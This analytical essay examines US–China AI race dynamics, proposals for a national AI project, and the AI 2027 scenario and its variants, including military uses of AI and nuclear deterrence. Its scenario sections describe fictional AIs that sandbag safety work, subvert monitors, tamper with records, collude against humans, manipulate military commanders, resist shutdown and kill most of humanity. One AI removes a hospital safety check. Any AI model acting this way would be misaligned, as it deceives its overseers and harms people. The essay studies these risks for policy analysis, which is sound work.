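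Aschenbrenner also draws his favourite argument for secrecy from the wartime project. Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly agreed. A German physicist measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would absorb too many neutrons. Without Fermi's figures to correct the mistake, the Germans pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive wrong turn. One unpublished result can therefore matter a great deal, but Szilard had to persuade a small circle of physicists, while thousands of people at AI companies had access to important secrets when the essay appeared.

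The parallel with the atomic bomb is also weaker because the government was the bomb's only customer, while AI companies have commercial products, investors and foreign users. A government that took control of these companies would have to decide what to do about all three. Aschenbrenner points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. Even his version of a national project would therefore leave far more in private hands than the nuclear programme does.

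### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly so that the United States can slow down and still be ahead. He suggests that the project might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead. With the smaller lead, he expects the project to keep racing despite the danger.

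A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner complains that no AI company has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, and he isn't confident that a government project would handle the decision competently. A government that has told its public that a few months could decide the country's survival may find it very hard to give up six months of its lead.

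Aschenbrenner calls the hope of agreeing a safety treaty with China first "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they will also understand how much they could gain by winning. His main concern is breakout, in which one party abandons a treaty and races ahead before the others can respond. If two nuclear powers have thousands of warheads each, one gains almost nothing by secretly building another 200, because the other can still destroy it. But if both have disarmed completely, the same 200 warheads could let the cheater dominate. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the disarmed case because even a few months of secret progress could be decisive.

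That argument is strongest if cheating is quick and hard to detect. If a party had to build a new data centre to cheat, the others would have time to react. The danger is greater if both sides keep huge data centres running for permitted uses, since either could secretly switch its own to a forbidden training run.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. A closer group of allies would build the AI together, as Britain and the United States agreed to do with nuclear weapons in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943.

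The timing looks like the weakest part of the plan. China has the most reason to negotiate when it sees that it's losing, but that is also when it has the most reason to attack, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues. Aschenbrenner sees the danger and hopes an early offer would prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have to trust a promise from a country that could soon break it without consequences, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what would make the promise credible.

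### From the essay to Washington

The idea of a national project reached Congress five months later in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the annual report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The chapter urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

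It's unclear how much Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission, since people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years. The recommendation is cruder than his essay. It defines AGI as two very different goals: AI that is as good as humans, and AI that beats the best of them at everything. The report is nearly 800 pages long but offers no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

The idea of using part of a lead to work on safety also disappeared. When Axios (2025) asked about the risk of losing control, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the programme, replied that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, though he acknowledged there were risks to confront along the way. His answer addresses who should own a superintelligence that obeys its owner, but not the risk that it might disobey.

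Others made similar proposals. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, called for AGI "moonshot" programmes modelled on past efforts such as the Manhattan Project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would require. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but unlike him, they argue that the United States has "no lead for us to lose" until it secures its laboratories, because China can steal whatever the laboratories discover.

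Former special forces operators who inspected a data centre found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months with an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000. They also found that simple additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Many components come from China, and moving their production will take years, according to the report.

Harris and Harris want the United States to secure its research before speeding it up. They also want it to actively slow China's progress, since faster American research might not leave enough time to solve the control problem. Their project would include a way to halt development if a serious security breach occurred or control looked too difficult. They want to keep the option of never building superintelligence, which goes further than Aschenbrenner's temporary pause.

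Funding is another difference from the wartime model. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Harris and Harris report that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. They propose letting private investors keep profits from models that the project could safely sell, while the government pays for security and control. Most specialists they consulted didn't think the government could run the project well from day to day.

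### Provoking China

Publicly declaring a race could create the rival effort it was meant to beat. Aschenbrenner replies that China will join anyway, because rapid advances, trillion-dollar data centres and soaring revenues would show Beijing what was at stake. He therefore thinks the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He would offer to share the benefits to give other countries less reason to compete.

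But elsewhere in the essay he calls it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably don't yet take AGI seriously, and so aren't yet using their most extreme methods of espionage. If so, announcing a Manhattan Project would give up an advantage his own security plan depends on. Even if China would eventually race anyway, by his account a delay of a year or two would be valuable.

Harris and Harris concede that a national project would encourage China to accelerate and to sabotage American work. They also say the project would use too much energy to hide. They reply that China is already competing about as hard as it can, citing a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The Chinese plan shows a serious commitment to AI, but a country could want the same infrastructure for ordinary economic reasons.

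Kuiken told Axios that the United States shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. Waiting for certainty could do harm, but the missile race of the late 1950s shows that acting on an inflated estimate does harm too. A policy of always assuming the worst would make such an overestimate hard to notice.

### Secrecy and control at home

A secret project could also give a few officials enormous power with little outside scrutiny. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner replies that leaving superintelligence to companies would be worse, since a chief executive might gain the power to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doesn't want to repeat the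 secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

This is a reasonable argument against private control, but it relies on institutions that superintelligence could weaken. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings. An American president with the same forces wouldn't need generals who might refuse an order. Senate confirmation would affect who got the job, but it wouldn't limit what they could do with such an army.

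Harris and Harris are less confident in existing institutions and say that the usual checks on power "simply fall apart" in the face of superintelligence. They recommend protection for whistleblowers, direct contact between overseers and researchers, and a rule that several people must approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. They admit that security would still require restricting information to a small group, and that checks and balances slow a project down. A project with a long lead would have time for these checks, but one with a short lead would have to fit them into the same few months as its safety research.

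## AI 2027: how rivalry shapes the decision to slow down

In *AI 2027*, the American project is about two months ahead when its researchers begin to suspect that their best AI is working against them. Aschenbrenner expected a project with such a small lead to keep racing. The American project does so in one ending and slows down in the other. In both endings, China's leaders come to want a pause, and the Americans turn them down.

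### How China gets within two months

When the story's rivalry begins in mid-2026, China has about 12% of world compute and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's General Secretary has long preferred factories to software firms, but hawks in the Communist Party convince him that he can no longer ignore AI. He begins merging Chinese AI research into one effort led by DeepCent. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of the year they also share model weights and split tasks between their data centres. The government builds a heavily guarded data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips.

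China is still short of chips, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security after a theft. Acting early would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, they may no longer be able to get in. In February 2027, they steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours.

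Shortly before the theft, the White House discussed nationalising OpenBrain but only added security requirements to its contract. The White House now orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

By August 2027, China's share of world compute has fallen to 10%. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI gives it a progress multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain, and the United States has tightened its restrictions on chip exports. The theft brought China close, but China can now expect to fall further behind.

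### Two votes out of ten

In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, which make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

Readers of the story know this, but the people at OpenBrain have only clues. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internals also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. But these tools give false alarms, and an AI that does safety research has to think about deception sometimes. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3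 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable.

A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Many members of Congress say stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials.

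Concerned researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on an AI that may be trying to take over. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or quickly negotiate a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

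In AI 2027, the company executives and government officials who decide whether to slow down also have the most power to lose. A slowdown could end the company's lead over its competitors and the country's lead over its rivals. The group making the decision includes no one from Congress or from the foreign governments that want a pause.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two members switching sides. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending, so it doesn't really explain why the votes differ. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point.

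### What slowing down costs

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate in secret. It brings in several dozen outside experts, making its alignment team about five times larger. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

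Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice if it started plotting. It speeds up AI research only about 20 times, while Agent-4 could by then speed it up 70 times. OpenBrain therefore loses about 50 months of progress at the human pace, or roughly four years, for every month it uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up.

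The American government makes up for this with compute. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. They sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, and their leaders get places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, so it goes from having about twice as much compute as DeepCent to five times as much. Compute matters more than it once did, because AIs now do all the research in both countries and brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by another 25%, and later by 40%.

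The mathematical models suggested that a government could make a race safer by merging its own developers, and in AI 2027 a merger does make a slowdown possible. But the government can do this only once, because no large American competitors are left to absorb afterwards. The merger also puts the world's most powerful AI under a committee of 10 to 20 people, a few of whom fantasise about taking over the world. Those few hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

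The merger doesn't gain OpenBrain much time either. By February 2028, its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, a small lead given that OpenBrain has five times the compute. When OpenBrain builds its first superintelligence, Safer-4, in April, some researchers beg for more time to check whether it is safe. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, much as the majority did in the race ending, but this time the AI happens to be aligned.

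That outcome takes a lot of luck. OpenBrain goes from an AI that is plotting against it to a trustworthy one, Safer-2, in about three months. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the team had tried to write a slowdown that would also work if alignment took much longer, but couldn't find a realistic way for the two countries to give the project that much time. This is weak evidence that a country would need an agreement with its rival to slow down for longer than a few months, since it may only reflect what a few writers could imagine.

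### Four missed chances for a treaty

In AI 2027, the two governments have four main chances to agree on a slowdown before superintelligence arrives. The first, in August 2027, comes before the story splits into two endings. The second, in November, is in the race ending, and the last two are in the slowdown ending.

| Date | State of the race | The opening | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | China is two months behind and likely to fall further back | China approaches American diplomats about arms control | American officials would rather widen their lead |
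| November 2027 | China is three months behind | The General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions for a pause | OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" |
| December 2027 | The AIs are about equal, but OpenBrain has five times the compute | China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one | Neither side wants to appear to give in or fully trusts verification |
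| February 2028 | OpenBrain is slightly ahead again | Its AI, Safer-3, suggests a compromise as one of three strategies | The president prefers to win and expects that he could still make a deal before a war went nuclear |

In November, the General Secretary has two reasons to want a pause. He thinks a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI might escape human control. Most Americans also support negotiations, but the president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders, and the race continues.

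Verification is a serious obstacle only in December. An appendix to the scenario considers four ways to check on a rival:

- Intelligence agencies could look for secret training runs, but a rival could hide one from them.
- Inspectors could make sure that chips are switched off. This is the most reliable method, but it means giving up an enormous amount of useful computing.
- Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing.
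- AI might make lie detectors good enough to use on officials, though politicians would probably resist them.

Each country would assume that the other had some hidden data centres. A secret site with 5% of a country's previous compute could do research at only about 5% of the previous speed, so these sites wouldn't matter much at first. Over several years, they would favour whichever country was better at cheating. Kokotajlo and his colleagues conclude that the main problem in December is political. Katzke and Futerman thought that imperfect checks could be enough, but the leaders in the story want a guarantee.

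Throughout *AI 2027*, the country that is behind wants a pause, and the country that is ahead refuses. In October, the Americans argue that their two-month lead is too small to risk on a slowdown, but in November they treat a three-month lead as a reason not to negotiate. If a small lead makes slowing down look dangerous and a slightly larger one makes it look unnecessary, the leader may not want to stop at any size of lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning, because that is when the Americans in the story lose interest in a deal.

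In AI 2027, China behaves very differently from the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, which raced because it saw a chance to overtake. DeepCent has too little compute to expect to overtake, so a mutual pause would protect China from falling further behind. China's leaders might be much less interested in a treaty if they expected to steal another model or double their chip supply. A laggard's attitude probably depends on whether it expects the gap to grow or shrink, as well as on the gap's size.

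China never slows down alone. In January 2028, it suspects its own AI is misaligned, but it chooses a quick fix that won't reduce performance and persuades itself that the fix works. China is therefore playing a stag hunt, meaning it would slow down if it trusted the United States to do the same. But for most of the story, the United States would rather race even if China held back. Better verification would help China trust a deal without giving the United States a reason to want one.

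### Why the AIs write the final treaties

Both endings do include a treaty between the United States and China, but it comes after superintelligence, and the AIs design it.

In the race ending, each country's AI persuades its military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves with the help of robot factories. In 2029, the AIs propose to end the standoff by jointly designing a new AI, Consensus-1, that cares about the success of both countries. Each country will replace its existing AI with Consensus-1, and international monitors will check that both do so. But the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between their own goals. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

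In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned, but the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, isn't. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats say they can prove DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them access to its weights. China suspects a trick. The Americans then provide tests for China to run in its own data centres, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, because it runs security there. The dispute isn't resolved, because China would need to trust either its rival or the AI its rival accuses.

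DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 falsely tells Beijing that the deal is an ordinary peace treaty. Two years later, DeepCent-2 sabotages the Chinese government's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the government falls.

There is a reasonable argument that AI could help the two governments keep such a treaty without trusting each other. Neither can prove that it will keep a promise next year, but together they could build an AI whose main goal is to enforce the agreement. Each would gradually replace its chips with new ones that run only that AI. If one country broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that 30% of its own computing infrastructure as well as the other country's entire infrastructure. The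 treaty AI would also help hunt for hidden chips, so inspectors wouldn't need to find every one themselves.

The governments would have to trust the AI instead. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre runs Consensus-1, but not what goals Consensus-1 has. The governments have no independent way to find out, because by then they depend on their AIs for advice, security and negotiation. In the race ending, both governments sign a treaty that their own AIs have designed against their interests, and in the slowdown ending China does. *AI 2027* suggests that people would have to make an agreement before governments hand over this much responsibility, but both governments pass up every such chance.

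### Three close American competitors

OpenBrain's large lead over other American companies simplifies the plot because one committee can decide for the whole American frontier. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose this setup in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting much of the story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could probably have predicted this from how compute was spread across several companies.

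He expects closer competition to have mixed effects. Companies would race against one another as well as against China, which could make them less careful. They would also release their best models sooner, so the public would have a better idea of what AI could do. Several companies could limit one another's power, but a government that favoured one could help it crush the others.

Steven Veld, with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo, explored such a race in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026). In this version, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

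Competition pushes the companies to release their AIs early. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The public is furious, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain.

When news of Agent-4's apparent misalignment leaks, the government can turn to another advanced American AI, Elaris's Elara-3. The president orders the two AIs to test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the results are unclear. The White House still decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down. Having a good substitute makes this decision easier, but the United States still falls behind China for the first time. Agent-4 had expected trouble and let Chinese hackers steal it, and it helped DeepCent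 improve DeepCent's AI. The president then transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

After the shutdown, surviving copies of Agent-4 publish its weights online and offer their services to governments around the world. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. Some countries that fear American dominance threaten to bomb American data centres. Iran attacks one with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades it to negotiate.

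The three AIs reach a secret deal in which DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. They also design a public treaty, whose signatories first shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. Over the next year, the signatories install chips that run only the treaty AI, and a speed limit then replaces the ban on AI progress. This slowdown is much larger than any in *AI 2027*, but the United States accepts it only after military attacks and threats from hostile AIs.

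The variant doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and the AIs more manipulative. Veld was surprised to end up with another treaty written by AIs. Other endings ran into problems, and Veld isn't sure whether that reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

Kokotajlo found the upheaval in this version a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises. He also admitted a flaw in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 simply lets people shut it down. A real AI with its abilities would probably resist. If so, the original story makes a late slowdown look less dangerous than it would be, because OpenBrain loses research speed and its lead but never has to deal with an escaped AI.

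### Changes to the dates

The authors have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later since 2025. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s, and it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, responded to such reports by showing that their estimates had moved only gradually.

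The forecasts soon shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which followed *AI 2040*, shortened the forecasts slightly more. It estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story.

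FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timeline forecast, predicted that AI would take about three times as long to outperform the best programmers as the other forecasters expected. The pace measured up to mid-2026 was much closer to the original scenario than to FutureSearch's estimate.

Veld argues that the rivalry would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of the intelligence explosion matters more than its date. That seems right about the pressure on the leading project. But a delay of several years would give China time to make more chips and engineers time to develop ways to verify a treaty, and either could change who wants one. The scenario's account of China already needs some revision. The AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, but it had seen no sign of the merged national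 effort that begins the rivalry in the story.

Two changes to the team's method may matter more for the choice to slow down than the dates do. The team's model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. This makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely, so a two-month lead would probably be worth somewhat less. The team also made clear that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible and governments don't slow it down, so an early date is not a prediction that governments will decide to race.

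### Is the AI really misaligned?

The case for slowing down in October 2027 depends on Agent-4 being dangerous, which the scenario doesn't derive from a model as it does compute shares. Asked on AXRP how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just the typical view in the team when they started. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The team gave the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

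A critic who expects alignment to be easy can therefore accept the rest of the plot and still side with the six members who vote to continue. The best reply is that even a fairly small probability of misalignment could justify the slowdown, unless the members thought that losing to China would be almost as bad as everyone dying. Slowing down unnecessarily would lose the United States a two-month lead, which it could partly win back by merging its companies, whereas continuing with a misaligned Agent-4 would kill everyone.

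Another objection is that the story overestimates how strongly people would react. A commenter on Veld's version doubted that the public would care about four deaths in a hospital and thought an accident might need to kill around 10,000 people to change policy. In the slowdown ending, public anger helps produce a majority on a committee that would otherwise have little reason to stop, so the race ending becomes more likely if the public loses interest after a day.

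Some readers may also have come away from the story more afraid of China than of AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. That is a fair objection to slowing down alone, and China does keep racing in the slowdown ending. But Chinese leaders in the story ask for a mutual pause in August, November and December 2027, and the American government never agrees.

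## Military AI in AI 2027 and the evidence about it

In *AI 2027*, American leaders reject a pause partly because they expect a lead in AI to become a lead in weapons. Whether they are right depends on what AI could do to a rival's computers, factories and nuclear forces, and on how far generals would let it take over the fighting.

### From contracts to command

In the story, the US Defense Department quietly starts buying services from OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow progress. Officials become much more interested in early 2027, when OpenBrain shows them Agent-2. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond.

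In AI 2027, defence officials are asking by August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead might leave an enemy "blind and defenseless". The president wonders if it is safe to connect AI to the networks commanders use to direct their forces, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. So far the military has only tried out older models for data analysis and surveillance.

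In the ending where the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the military gives up this caution in 2028. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, tells American commanders that China is using AI to build advanced drones, robots and missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons that resist these threats. The commanders reluctantly take humans out of military decisions. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

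The evidence from 2026 fits the slow start better than the sudden finish. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the military to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The paper concluded in February 2026 that either AI wasn't yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power, or nobody had found the right way to use it. Models have become much more capable since then, so the military's difficulty in adopting AI may now be the bigger obstacle.

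Armies can adopt new technology quickly when they are fighting for survival, as Ukraine did with drones. The commanders in AI 2027 believe they are in a similar position.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover conventional weapons, and they don't stop an AI from shaping the advice that a human decision-maker receives, which is how Agent-5 gets its power in AI 2027.

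### Warnings that nobody can check

AI 2027 doesn't explain why neither government checks what its AI says about the other's weapons, but the story suggests several reasons. Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of human ones, so human engineers can't easily judge which weapons are possible. The older AIs meant to monitor Agent-5 no longer provide an independent opinion, because it has subverted the monitoring system. The Chinese AI isn't an independent source either, since the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans.

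Asking the other government wouldn't help, because it would deny preparing a first strike even if it were preparing one. Both countries then start building weapons in response to the warnings, which makes the warnings partly true. By 2029, they have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and bird-sized drones that hunt the smaller ones.

A government could protect itself by keeping human analysts with their own satellite images and informants. But the analysts would need time to investigate, and each AI tells its government that the enemy is only months from an advantage.

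A similar problem would affect any treaty on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two countries could sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to predict what their own military AIs would recommend in a crisis.

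### What the cyberattacks achieve

In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028, so work that would otherwise take it 30 days takes 40, and later 50. Some of the delay comes from precautions, such as testing its data repeatedly in case the Americans have corrupted it. OpenBrain takes similar precautions but loses less time to them.

Because DeepCent's main site is cut off from outside networks, the American AIs target its supply of new chips, its small staff and its electricity.

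A 40% slowdown lasting six months would set DeepCent back 2.4 months, slightly more than OpenBrain's lead when the committee voted. This is a large effect, but it falls far short of leaving China blind and defenceless. The percentages are also guesses, and the scenario's notes cite theoretical work as predicting that cyber defenders will eventually gain the advantage as AI improves.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon suggests that cyberattacks could even discourage war. If both sides may have hacked each other, neither side's commanders can be confident that a complex operation will work. The danger is greater if only one side can both find the intruders in its own systems and disable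 the enemy's systems. Fearon thinks that could give an attacker a big advantage, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

### What a six-month lead is worth

An army of robots has to be built in factories, so it can't appear in weeks the way software improvements can. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting 10% of its car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting car factories in February 2028 and expects production of all kinds of robots to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. At the same rate of one robot per car, that would take the entire capacity of the American car industry.

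The scenario assumes that this conversion goes about five times faster than the switch to war production in the Second World War. AIs direct every step, down to telling individual workers which part to install. After that, growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a self-sufficient robot economy might double in size in about a year. They note that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a car factory doesn't make all the machines, chips and materials it needs.

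How much a country gains from a head start depends largely on the doubling time. Suppose two countries start identical robot industries that grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier. The table shows how many times larger the earlier starter's stock of robots and factories would be.

| Time for industry to double | With a two-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, about the rate of today's economy | 1.01 | 1.02 |
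| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 2 | 8 |

If industry doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead is half a doubling ahead and has about 1.4 times as much industry as its rival. If industry doubles every two months, the same lead is three doublings, or 8 times as much. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up roughly 30 times over a few years. That implies a doubling time of seven or eight months, so a six-month lead would give a country about 1.7 times as much industry.

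Attackers traditionally want a threefold advantage against prepared defences. For a six-month lead to provide that through numbers alone, industry would have to double about every 3.8 months. A 1.4-fold advantage probably wouldn't decide a war between major powers, but an eightfold advantage might.

The countries would also need to start with similar industries, since a rival that began with 1.4 times as many factories could cancel out a six-month lead if factory numbers doubled every year. The leader would then have to switch its factories to making weapons at the right time. In the race ending, most new capacity goes into building more capacity. If the leader had 1.4 times its rival's output but devoted 20% of it to weapons while the rival devoted 40%, the rival would produce about 1.4 times as many weapons.

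Armies would then have to learn to use the new weapons, which Fearon expects to involve thousands of separate decisions. Robots that learn quickly could shorten this process but not eliminate it. The rival would also have to hold off attacking while the leader built up its forces.

Better AI might matter more than extra robots. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps in which a move looks good at first but turns out badly many steps later. If one side's AI can plan past that point and the other's can't, the first side can set traps that its opponent can't see. A small improvement in planning could therefore produce a sudden military advantage. This is a plausible way for a short lead to matter, but the argument is still theoretical, and nobody knows how common such traps are in real wars.

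### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Even an eightfold advantage in robots might not let a country invade a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon argues that the main effect of nuclear weapons is to let a weak state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, an attacker would have to destroy all of these weapons before the weak state could use them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

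Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one is deployed, detection technology would be decades beyond anything their designers expected.

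One possible route is better superconductors, which can serve as extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Current superconductors need very low temperatures, which makes them difficult to use at sea. Researchers were using AI to look for materials that work at higher temperatures, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

An attacker would have to find all of a country's submarines and destroy them at nearly the same time. If the country had ten submarines at sea and an attack on each had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%. To be 99% sure, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each one. It would also have to destroy mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads. Nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably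 estimate the chance of success.

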